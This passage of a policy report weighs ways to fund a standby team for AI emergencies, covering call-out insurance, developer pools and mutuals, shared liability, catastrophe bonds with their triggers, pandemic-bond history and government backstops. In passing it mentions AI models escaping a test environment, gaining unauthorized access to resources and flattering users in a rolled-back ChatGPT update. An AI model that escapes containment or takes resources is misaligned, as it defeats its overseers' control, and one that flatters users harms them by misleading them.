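The people making the optimistic case also stand to gain from it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although he did the research behind the argument before joining and without its funding. The company also employs four of the contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Others work for the insurer QBE, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and only Trout necessarily endorses every claim in it. These interests don't make the data wrong, but they are a reason to have the loss-ratio analysis repeated by someone who doesn't sell insurance.

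The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the longer paper behind his argument, Trout finds that insurance reduces harm only when clients had little reason to be careful and the insurer does enough to reduce risk to outweigh the moral hazard it creates. The potential gain is largest for catastrophes that harm outsiders and smallest for small risks and accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because the fear of losing business already encourages care.

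Policy limits give insurers the strongest reason to prevent small and medium losses, where Trout expects the least benefit, and no reason to limit damage that goes far beyond their cover. Trout favours a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and expects it to need a government mandate. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts therefore apply most strongly to the ordinary commercial insurance that developers can buy today.

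### Insuring only the call-out cost

Private insurance may be better suited to covering the cost of calling out a standby response than to covering the disaster itself. An insurer that covers a developer's liability for an AI catastrophe faces claims up to its policy limit and years of argument over who caused the harm. If it agreed to pay only the $1 billion call-out cost in the running example, it would know the most it could lose, and it would pay when the developer used the response.

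Not knowing the odds also matters less here. Claims would average $1 million a year if the yearly chance of a call-out were 0.1%, and $20 million if it were 2%. Investors who wanted a 5% return for putting $1 billion at risk would expect $50 million a year on top of claims, so this twentyfold difference in the odds would change the premium by less than 40%. An insurer that spread the same capital across unrelated risks could charge less.

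Such a policy would be large by the standards of 2026. Covering $1 billion would take 20 specialist insurers, each offering the top limit of $50 million. They would also want protection against false alarms, such as a requirement that the developer pay the first $100 million of any call-out.

A developer with over $100 billion in cash, as Anthropic had in November 2026, could pay the $1 billion itself and save the premium. The insurance would be worth more to a smaller developer, or to a group of hospitals that needed cash for extra staff within days. Either would still have to pay separately for the team.

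## Pooling the cost among AI developers

Developers could also pay for the response together. A pool suits the readiness cost better than insurance does, because that cost is certain and the members only have to agree on how to divide it. In the five-developer example, the team costs $200 million a year and is worth $70 million a year to each firm, so an equal split leaves each firm $30 million a year better off. But real developers vary widely in size, and a startup is unlikely to agree to pay as much as Google.

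### Dividing the bill

Suppose the five firms pay in proportion to revenue instead, and they earn 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the industry's total. Whether they would all join depends on how the $350 million of benefit falls:

| Share of revenue | Yearly bill | Net gain if every firm benefits by $70 million | Net gain if benefits follow revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | −$30 million | $75 million |
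| 30% | $60 million | $10 million | $45 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| 5% (two firms) | $10 million each | $60 million each | $7.5 million each |

If every firm benefits by $70 million, the largest would do better with no team at all, so it leaves, which raises the other firms' bills. The firm with 30% of the revenue now owes $120 million and leaves too. The firm with 10% then owes $100 million and also leaves. The two smallest firms would have to pay $100 million each, more than the team is worth to them, so the pool ends.

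If benefits are proportional to revenue, every firm gains more than it pays, so all five have reason to stay, provided the team would refuse to help a firm that left. Splitting the cost equally would fail here, because the three smallest firms would each pay $40 million for a benefit of $35 million or less.

A voluntary pool therefore has to charge roughly according to benefit. If every firm benefits by $70 million, the pool could cap each bill at $65 million. The two largest firms would pay the cap, the middle one $35 million and the two smallest $17.5 million each, and all five would gain more than they paid. A compulsory pool can divide the cost on any basis, although a firm that loses $30 million a year will probably lobby to leave.

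The more realistic pattern depends on what the team does. Protecting the industry's reputation is worth most to the firm with the most sales. Help with a runaway model could be worth at least as much to a small developer as to a large one, since the small developer has fewer engineers.

Benefits are hard to measure, and every member has a reason to understate its own, so a real pool would need to base its charges on something outsiders can check. Friedman suggests charging by riskiness, estimated from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products. The proposal follows the example of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks by formula. Computing power, model size and revenue are fairly easy to count, but they measure size better than danger. A developer that used a fifth more computing power to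 monitor its models could be charged more as a result.

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) also proposes adjusting contributions for safety practices, such as audits and incident response procedures, and publishing the formula so that members can see how much each improvement would save them. A pool that funds a standby team could give discounts to developers that keep a tested earlier version of each model and have rehearsed with the team.

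The pool can split the $1 billion call-out cost differently from the readiness cost. Charging all of it to the firm whose model failed would encourage firms to be careful, but it would also give that firm a reason to delay calling for help. A compromise is to charge that firm the first $100 million and divide the rest equally among all five firms. The firm at fault would then owe $280 million and the other four $180 million each.

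### Who has to join

Compulsory membership deals with free-riding and with adverse selection, which arises because firms with weak safeguards have the most to gain from joining. The proposals differ on whom to compel. Trout would compel only the few developers at the frontier. Afroze would set up separate pools for finance, human resources and healthcare, each including companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as using AI in more than 10,000 employment decisions a year.

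The two approaches could be used together for standby responses. Only developers can withdraw a faulty model, so it makes sense for a pool of developers to be responsible for the team that would do this. A healthcare pool would be better placed to pay for drills and backup equipment in hospitals, and it could require companies that sell AI tools to hospitals to cover part of the cost.

Neither approach covers everyone who could cause an emergency. A national law can't easily make a foreign developer contribute, and a developer that has released an open-weight model may go out of business while other people keep running copies of it.

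### Paying before or after the emergency

A pool can collect money in advance or by retrospective assessment, in which members owe a contribution only after a loss. It must collect the readiness cost in advance, because the engineers need salaries before anything goes wrong. If it collects the call-out cost retrospectively, members don't have to tie up $1 billion that they will probably not need for decades.

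Members might not pay in time. In the example, an equal assessment would be $200 million per firm. If the firm whose model failed couldn't pay, the other four would each owe $250 million while frightened customers were cutting their spending. The team also needs money within hours. A reasonable compromise would be to hold enough cash for the first few weeks and have the members' banks guarantee the rest.

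Shipowners have long combined these methods. Their mutual insurers, known as protection and indemnity clubs, cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. According to Afroze, the 12 main clubs share any claim above $10 million. They jointly buy reinsurance that covers a single claim up to $3.1 billion, and an agreement to share larger losses raises the total cover to about $9 billion.

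Afroze proposes similar layers for AI. Each sector's pool would pay the first $50 million of a loss, all the pools together would pay the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above $500 million. Reinsurers would therefore pay half the cost of the $1 billion call-out.

An older paper, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), proposed compensating victims through guarantee schemes like those that protect bank customers. The schemes would pay people who couldn't win in court, for instance because nobody could have foreseen what the AI system did. The AI industry would provide some or all of the money, depending on what else governments wanted the schemes to achieve.

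Such a fund would compensate people faster than a lawsuit, but it could easily make developers less careful. Trout's example is the American fund for oil spills, whose main income is a fixed tax on every barrel. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, so the fund does nothing to encourage care. Trout considers this kind of scheme reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A fund that only compensates victims also does not change who pays for readiness.

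### The developers' mutual

A mutual is an insurer whose customers own it. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one for frontier developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Trout et al. argue that courts are too slow for this job, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation into what went wrong. All three work for the same AI insurance company.

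Trout's longer paper argues that ownership might matter because the savings from preventing an accident go to a mutual's members, whereas an ordinary insurer's go to its shareholders. Members also understand one another's technology and can put pressure on a careless member. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, although these cases don't show how many mutuals tried and failed.

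The mutual would put its members' own money at risk, which a standards body doesn't have to do. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly notes that car insurers fund an institute that rates the safety of cars, and that they want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes.

Trout doubts that developers would form a mutual on their own, and wants a law that makes them buy insurance. But if the law covered many companies and many kinds of harm with limits of around $100 million, Trout expects that insurers would compete for the business, make little effort to understand catastrophes, and exclude them from coverage if they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

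Trout would prefer a law that applies only to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophes. It would require cover of about $2 billion or more and forbid insurers from excluding dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. It would also rule out financially weak insurers and captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such policies. They told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and Trout expects the supply to run out well above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, so the premium could be as large as the readiness cost in the running example. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, which should be cheaper, and threaten to force insurers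 into a joint pool if developers didn't. Trout expects the forced pool to charge more and do less to prevent losses than a mutual would.

Like any other insurer, the mutual would have limited reason to pay for a standby response, because it covers losses only up to $2 billion. A response that cuts damage by 30% saves the mutual money only if the disaster would otherwise do less than about $2.9 billion of damage. Trout argues that a limit does little harm if it is high enough, because firms probably take much the same care beyond a certain level of damage. This is plausible for prevention, since the precautions that stop a $2 billion accident may also stop a $100 billion one, but less convincing for a response whose main value is in reducing an enormous loss to a very large one.

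The simplest solution is to fund the team separately from the insurance. The law or the mutual's own rules could require members to pay $200 million a year for the team, in addition to their premiums, whether or not the team would reduce the mutual's claims. The mutual would then mainly collect the money, hire the engineers and inspect members' preparations. Trout also thinks a specialised insurer would fit into a government's emergency plans better than a general one.

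If the mutual insured five members for $2 billion each, a weakness common to all their models could produce $10 billion of claims at once. If each member paid 10% of its limit a year, the mutual would need ten years of premiums to cover that, even with no other claims or expenses. It could require its members to pay more, but they would all be in trouble at the same time.

This is a serious objection to using a small pool for compensation. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, reverses Trout's arrangement, so that an industry pool absorbs smaller, recurring losses and federally backed reinsurance covers catastrophes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also has pools keep the routine losses and buy protection against the largest ones. For only five firms, that division looks safer, unless the mutual can buy a great deal of reinsurance.

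The objection is much weaker against a pool that pays only for readiness, because a $200 million bill for salaries and equipment stays the same even if several members' models fail together. But one team might then face five emergencies at once. Members would need to agree beforehand whose model gets attention first, or train enough of their own engineers to help.

### Making developers liable for one another

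Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would change what developers owe and let them decide how to respond. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. The idea comes from American states' guaranty associations, which protect a failed insurer's customers by having the surviving insurers contribute towards its unpaid claims.

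This would make a large difference in the running example. A developer with only $20 billion within claimants' reach gains nothing by paying for the response. If that developer caused the disaster, the other four would owe $80 billion without the response and $50 billion with it. Net of the call-out cost, the response would be worth the full $290 million a year to them, more than it costs to keep ready.

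The four would still have to act together, since each would save only about $72 million a year if they shared the liability equally. Friedman expects them to form mutuals or sign safety agreements, and notes that many of the largest American law firms insure one another despite competing for clients. The developers would also need enough money to pay the damages. If the four could pay only $50 billion between them, they would lose that amount with or without the response, so they would have no reason to fund it. The rule also has no effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

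Many people will find it unfair that careful firms pay for a careless one. Friedman answers that this exposure makes firms watch their rivals, and that someone always bears the costs a bankrupt firm can't pay. At present, the victims bear them. The law could also treat the other firms' contributions as loans that the firm at fault would have to repay over time.

Law firms in a mutual can monitor each other more easily than AI developers could. Developers guard their training methods, and few would let a competitor inspect them. An independent inspector working for all the firms could avoid this problem. Even then, a $50 billion bill might ruin several careful developers at once. Lawmakers could cap each firm's contribution, but a low cap would bring back the judgment-proof problem that the rule is supposed to solve.

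Deciding when the other firms become liable also involves a trade-off. By default, Friedman would have them pay only after the firm at fault has run out of money, which gives that firm the strongest reason to be careful. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could destroy a firm close to a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. Alternatively, the other firms could become liable once the firm at fault has paid a fixed sum or a percentage of what it can pay, or when a public authority decides. All of these come too late to fund a standby response, because courts may take years to settle what the firm owes. Shared liability can give developers a reason to build a response in advance, but they would still need a pool to pay for it.

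### How oil and nuclear companies came to share equipment

Other industries have built shared standby capacity. In 2010, after an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days while BP tried a series of improvised methods to stop it. That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a system for containing future blowouts. They formed the Marine Well Containment Company to keep it ready. BP and other operators joined later, and non-members can pay to use the equipment for a particular well.

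The companies had a strong commercial reason to act. The government had suspended deepwater drilling, and in November 2010 the offshore regulator required operators to show that they could get containment equipment before they could drill. The rule didn't require a particular supplier, and many smaller operators signed up with a rival group organised around Helix, a contractor whose ships had worked on the BP spill and did ordinary commercial jobs between emergencies.

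American nuclear operators began sharing emergency equipment after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the plant's reactors. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power, including by arranging outside help. The operators jointly set up two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, with pumps and generators that can reach any American plant within about a day. They also standardised the connections so that equipment from either centre would fit any plant. An AI response team would need equivalent standards, such as agreed ways to access a member's systems and shut down a model.

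The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. It insures operators against damage to their own plants and the cost of replacing lost power. After large losses, it can charge members up to ten times their annual premium. Federal rules require operators to carry roughly $1 billion of insurance for their own sites, and to spend any payout on stabilising the reactor and cleaning up before repairing anything else. An AI mutual could adopt a similar rule, requiring payouts after an emergency to go first to containment.

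In these cases, companies pooled equipment only after a disaster and under pressure from a regulator. Pools that share claims have sometimes formed before any disaster. Shipowners founded their first club in 1855, the year after a British law exposed them to new claims. American insurers formed nuclear liability pools in the 1950s, before any serious accident at a commercial plant, because the government pressed them to. Law firms seem to have formed pools because they faced the prospect of expensive claims, without a disaster or an order to prompt them.

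These few examples are all successes, so they can't show how often industries try to share costs and fail. They suggest that AI developers are more likely to share the cost of compensation voluntarily than that of a team that may never be needed. If governments don't want to wait for a disaster, the offshore rule is probably the best one to copy. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to show, before releasing a sufficiently dangerous model, that a competent team had agreed to help contain it. The developer could employ the team itself, join a pool or hire a contractor.

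### Competition law and newcomers

Pools require rivals to cooperate, which competition law may restrict. Developers fear that even genuine safety work could prompt an investigation by the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, according to Lawfare, and Anthropic has asked for clearer rules. Friedman thinks safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Friedman would allow the law that created shared liability to include an explicit exemption from competition law, to remove any doubt.

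Antitrust exemptions for AI have become a political issue. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on one attempt in September. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop competition law from deterring legitimate security work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big companies' request for an exemption a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

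Much of this argument is about agreements to slow down or coordinate the release of new models. A shared emergency team doesn't need such an agreement, because its members can split the cost of engineers and equipment while each decides alone what to sell and when. The legal risk rises if members can vote to make one of them withdraw a model, because they would then be deciding what happens to a competitor's product. An independent manager or a regulator should make that decision, using a trigger that the members accepted in advance.

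A pool could also keep newcomers out. If developers need membership to release a model, and the largest firms set the terms, those firms can demand entry fees or safety procedures that only a large firm can afford. *The Straits Times* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body modelled on the American self-regulator for brokers ("OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body", 2026). *The Information* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape"). If the same body ran a compulsory pool, startups would have to follow rules written by their three biggest competitors.

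Charging by revenue would help, since a startup with 0.1% of the industry's revenue would owe only $200,000 a year towards the $200 million team. The law could also require the pool to admit any developer on published terms, and let a developer use a different team that passed the same tests.

Even without newcomers to exclude, members might agree to keep standards low. Trout points out that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry may then prefer that nobody improves, because one developer with an excellent emergency team could make the others look negligent. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so members would gain nothing in court by keeping one another's preparations poor.

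## Catastrophe bonds and the choice of trigger

A pool of developers that calls out its emergency team needs up to $1 billion within days, and ordinary insurers offer far less. Investors could supply the money through a catastrophe bond, which pays them a high return, but they lose their money if a defined disaster happens. (This is different from the bond in Mengesha's registry, which a firm would forfeit for failing to act.) Insurers mainly use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. The market for these bonds and similar securities stood at $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* (2026), so it is large enough for a $1 billion bond.

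### How the bond works

Suppose the five-developer pool wants $1 billion for its call-out cost. The pool is the sponsor, meaning the party that buys the protection.

1. The pool sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond.
2. Investors pay the company $1 billion. A trustee holds this money as collateral in safe investments, where the developers and their creditors can't reach it.
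3. Every year the investors receive a coupon. It consists of the interest on the collateral plus a payment from the pool, known as the spread.
4. If the trigger is met, the company releases some or all of the collateral to the pool, and the investors lose that much of their principal.
5. If the bond reaches its end date first, often after about three years, the investors get their $1 billion back.

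In 2023 the insurer AXIS sold a bond that worked this way to cover large cyber losses. The bond's collateral went into a US Treasury money market fund, and investors stood to earn 9.75% a year above the fund's return, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

If the pool's bond has a 1% yearly chance of paying out and a spread of 5%, it costs $50 million a year for an average payout of $10 million. The other $40 million compensates investors for the risk of losing their entire principal. Over three years, the pool would pay $150 million and have a 97% chance of getting nothing back.

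In the running example, the response's average benefit exceeds its cost by $90 million a year. The bond would take $40 million of that, leaving $50 million. In return, the pool could pay for a call-out at once, without first collecting money from members whose sales might be collapsing. But like call-out insurance, the bond would not pay to keep a team ready, so the pool would still have to cover the $200 million readiness cost itself.

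### A proposal for AI developers

Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Each developer would sponsor bonds covering a specific set of large disasters, and regulators could require a minimum amount of cover for a licence. The spread paid to investors would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on the developer's score on a "Catastrophic Risk Index". Independent assessors would compile the index from evaluations of dangerous capabilities and audits of safety practices. Developers would have to publish measures of their technical and operational risks and let outsiders audit them, because investors could not otherwise price the bonds.

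To price the bonds, Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so the spread would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

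The same formula gives a spread of 5% to 7% for a bond with a 1% chance of paying out, so the price in the running example is at the low end. The amounts look small as compensation, since $500 million is 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster, but they look much more useful for funding a response, since $500 million would cover half the cost of the call-out.

The safety incentive is also modest at first. If a developer buys $100 million of cover, lowering the spread from 14% to 10% saves it $4 million a year, which is too little to justify building a $200 million team. The disclosure and audits might do more good than the discount, because customers, regulators and insurers could also use the results. Investors could also write readiness into the terms, for instance by charging a higher spread after the team fails a yearly drill.

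Rewarding preparation has a recent precedent. In February 2025 an insurance association in North Carolina priced a $600 million storm bond that encouraged measures to reduce damage beforehand. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) reports that it was the first such bond to succeed after several failed attempts.

### What the price would reveal

The bonds would also put a public price on the risk, which investors would revise as they learned more. Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, since it would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

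The price is harder to interpret than this implies. A 12% spread fits their formula if investors expect to lose 2% a year and want five times that on top, but also if they expect to lose 4% and want twice that on top. Investors usually charge extra for new kinds of bond because they are unfamiliar, and Artemis reports that the rating agency AM Best still sees some of this extra charge in cyber bonds.

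The lack of a market for a bond is also ambiguous evidence about the underlying risk. By early September 2026, no sponsor had sold a publicly tradable cyber bond that year. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market, not to a sharp rise in cyber risk. Investors might likewise refuse an AI bond for reasons other than the level of risk, such as a trigger they couldn't understand.

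Outsiders would learn more from comparing prices than from any single price. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger and end date and one had to pay 4 percentage points more interest, investors would probably consider that developer riskier. A sudden fall in the price of an existing bond would also be worth a regulator's attention.

### Three ways to trigger a payment

A trigger can pay out when losses are small or fail to pay when they are large. Insurers call this basis risk. As a remedy, *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, recommends a trigger that is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed to by everyone in advance. Hardly any trigger does well on all of these criteria and also matches the losses.

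A bond triggered by **actual losses** pays what the sponsor can prove it has lost. This matches the payment to the damage, but someone has to check the claims first, which typically takes months or years. Payment based on court-awarded damages, one of the options in the AI proposal, could take even longer.

A bond with a **measured index** as its trigger pays when a measurement, such as wind speed or the length of an outage, passes a threshold. The money can arrive within days or weeks. The reinsurer Hannover Re has used this approach for cloud computing failures, and its earlier bonds required an outage of more than 24 hours, according to Artemis. For AI, Reti and Weil suggest measuring whether a system has gained unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources. But a disaster can do enormous damage without affecting the chosen measurement.

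With an **official declaration** trigger, the bond pays when a named authority declares an emergency, much as American terrorism insurance law requires the Treasury to certify an attack. Officials can recognise an event that nobody foresaw. But Madhav and colleagues warn that politics can affect the decision, and that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency once money depends on it. Investors also find such decisions hard to predict, so they charge more.

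A slow fault is a hard case for all three. Suppose a developer updates a model that businesses use to pay invoices. Over six weeks, the model sends a small share of payments to the wrong accounts. About 20,000 businesses lose an average of $100,000 each, for a total of $2 billion, and the model never goes offline.

| Trigger | Result in this case | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Actual losses above $1 billion from a single event | Years of checking, and perhaps no payment if each business counts as a separate event | Treat all losses from one version of a model as one event |
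| Model offline for more than 24 hours | No payment | Have an independent laboratory test the model's error rate every day |
| Emergency declared by a government agency | Payment within days of the declaration, if the agency recognises the pattern | Agree beforehand what evidence the agency needs |

Very large sums can depend on how a contract defines a single event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the World Trade Center's leaseholder fought in court over whether the two plane impacts were one event or two. Most of the recent cyber bonds pay only if one major event causes losses above a threshold, according to the Geneva Association (2026). Artemis (2026) reports that the investment manager Man Group expects this design to protect investors from the turbulence that models like Claude Mythos may cause. The sponsor would then bear many medium-sized losses itself.

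A bond that instead paid whenever the developer withdrew its model would cover the invoice fault, but it would let the developer decide when to collect. Pandemic insurance has a similar problem, because governments report the case counts that determine whether they get paid. The daily tests avoid this problem only if the developer can't choose or see them in advance, and they would miss a fault in any task the laboratory hadn't included.

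Combining triggers is probably best. Reti and Weil suggest that a measured failure could move the money into escrow until a court confirmed liability. This suits compensation, but a response can't wait for a court. For a call-out, a warning from the daily tests could release $100 million at once so that the team could start work. An independent panel could release more once it had confirmed the fault.

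A bond that covers only the call-out can also base its payout on actual costs without much delay, because the pool has to add up only the team's bills, not the losses of 20,000 businesses. To guard against unnecessary call-outs, the pool could again pay the first $100 million itself, and an independent manager could decide when to send the team.

The parties should test their chosen trigger against past and imagined events before selling the bond. OpenAI's 2025 rollback of a ChatGPT update that flattered users clearly should not release $1 billion. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in 2026 is a harder case, and investors and developers should find out beforehand whether they agree on if it should release the money.

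### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The closest test of the idea comes from disease outbreaks. After money was slow to arrive during West Africa's Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to pay for emergency responses in the poorest countries. In June 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that transferred the same risk to insurers. According to the World Bank (2017), investors wanted to buy far more than was on offer, so the bank could pay lower coupons than it had expected.

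The cover came in two classes. The terms below are from the 2017 announcement and the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), and the split of the COVID-19 payment follows from them:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Main diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and similar viruses, coronaviruses |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Bond coupon above LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
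| Share available for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Payment for COVID-19 | About $46 million | $150 million |

The first problem emerged during an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and had killed about 1,700 people by July 2019. The bonds would have paid $45 million for 250 confirmed deaths, but only if at least 20 people had also died in a second country. Only a few died in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *The devil’s in the detail*). GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* argued that if any outbreak should trigger the bond, it was this one.

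Madhav and colleagues partly defend the trigger. The bonds were for epidemics that crossed borders, and this one barely did, so they think critics should have objected to the decision to cover only such epidemics. This is fair to the people who wrote the formula, but the bonds still did not help clinics in Congo. The facility also had a separate cash fund, which a committee could spend without the strict trigger. The fund paid $50 million towards the same outbreak in 2019, after paying $11.4 million for an earlier one.

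The bonds paid out for COVID-19, but slowly. The rules required at least 12 weeks to have passed since the outbreak began, and 250 deaths across the countries that borrow from the World Bank, a wider group than those eligible for the money. At least two countries had to have 20 or more deaths each. Cases also had to be growing exponentially, which took another two weeks of data to determine. The growth rule was so complicated that professional investors disagreed in April 2020 about whether the virus had met it, according to Gulf Times. The riskier bonds had already fallen to a few cents on the dollar in March, so investors expected a payout before the conditions were met.

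The outside firm that did the calculation confirmed on 16 April that the virus had met every condition. The facility received $63.34 million from the swaps on 24 April and $132.51 million from the bonds on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. These payments came 16 and 19 weeks after China reported the outbreak. The last of the $195.84 million reached the 64 recipient countries by the end of September.

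Delay can greatly increase the cost of a response. Tacheva and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of responding effectively to the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. The World Bank could argue that COVID-19 reached the poorest countries late, since they had only 0.62% of reported cases when the virus met the trigger. That weakens the charge that the money came too late for them, but an AI emergency could reach every country on the same day.

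The facility did quite well as insurance, but only because a pandemic arrived just before the bonds expired. Donor governments paid $107.2 million in premiums over three years and received $195.84 million for COVID-19. According to *Consider inequality*, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance criteria. Without a pandemic, the donors could have given the whole $107.2 million to Ebola responders instead. The World Bank did not renew the cover when it ended in July 2020.

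The cash fund is the part most worth copying for an AI pool. The pool could keep $50 million for an independent manager to spend on an emergency that the bond's trigger had missed. The facility's rules also confirm the limits of a bond, since countries could use its money only for outbreaks that had already reached them, not for preparedness.

### How unclear wording delays payment

Even a large, undisputed loss can take years to settle if the contract is vague. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide. It disabled tens of thousands of computers at the American drug maker Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck had property insurance against "all risks", but its insurers refused to pay because the policy excluded "hostile or warlike action". The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military for the attack.

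A New Jersey court sided with Merck in late 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges found that the exclusion was meant for traditional military action and didn't cover a cyberattack on a company far from any fighting. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

An AI bond could easily cause the same argument. If a hostile government used a developer's model to shut down a power grid, investors could call the attack an act of war. They could also dispute whether the model caused the damage or merely helped attackers who would have succeeded anyway. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers may repeat the ambiguity that proved costly in cyber insurance.

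Tighter exclusions only partly solve the problem. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed cyberattacks from specialised cyber policies, but someone still has to establish which attacks a state was behind. A bond for a standby response can avoid most of these disputes by paying for the call-out whatever the cause. The engineers have to isolate the model whether a foreign army, a criminal or a bug made it dangerous. Investors would charge more for such broad cover, but the pool could rely on having the money.

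### Is the bond worth its price?

A bond ties up a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover, which is expensive. An insurer can hold less capital than the total cover it sells. If it sells five unrelated policies of $1 billion, each with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, two or more claims would fall in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. The insurer would therefore nearly always need no more than $1 billion of capital, while five separate bonds would need $5 billion of collateral.

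The insurer loses this advantage if a single faulty model could cause all five claims. The advantage is also of little use to a developer that can't find an insurer willing to cover $1 billion. A bank's promise to lend the money when the pool needs it is a stronger alternative to the bond than insurance is. For rich developers, this promise would probably cost less than $50 million a year. But they would have to repay the loan, so the bond is worth considering mainly for sponsors that the disaster might leave unable to repay.

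Investors also know less than the developer, which has seen its own test results, so they face the same adverse selection as insurers and would charge every developer more. Audits reduce this problem but can't eliminate it, because auditors may test for the wrong things. Developers can also be mistaken about their own models, as OpenAI was about the model that escaped. A bond that pays only for containment at least limits what a developer could gain by hiding bad news, since the developer can't keep the money as profit.

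The last difficulty is that an AI disaster could trigger the bonds and damage financial markets at the same time. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, which is much of the reason investors like hurricane bonds. Reti and Weil accept that an AI disaster would probably push down the shares of AI companies, so investors could lose money on both their bonds and their shares. They suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but such bets cost money, and investors would want a higher spread to pay for them.

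If the collateral is safe, a market crash need not stop the payment, because the trustee already holds the money. In 2008 four catastrophe bonds ran into trouble because the bank that had guaranteed the value of their collateral, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt. Short-term government debt is much safer, although the trustee and the banks would still need a way to move the money if the emergency had disabled their computers.

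Replacing the bond afterwards would be harder. Investors who had just lost $1 billion might demand a far higher spread or refuse to buy at all, which would leave the pool without cover for a second emergency. Sponsors enter and leave the market even without a disaster. In 2025 no new sponsor entered the public cyber bond market, and two earlier ones looked unlikely to renew, according to S&P analysts quoted by Artemis. An AI pool could reduce this risk by selling three smaller bonds that expired in different years, so that its cover would not all expire at once, although a single emergency could still use up all three.

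## Government backstops for losses beyond private means

A $1 billion bond could pay for a call-out, but private money is unlikely to cover a $100 billion disaster. Unless a government paid, the victims would bear most of the loss. A backstop is a government's advance promise to bear losses above what private money covers. The United States has one backstop law for nuclear accidents and another for terrorism, and the main proposals for AI borrow from them.

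### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, insurers would not sell enough cover for companies to risk building nuclear power plants. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry can owe the public for an accident and settles beforehand how it would pay. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every site with a large reactor must carry this cover.
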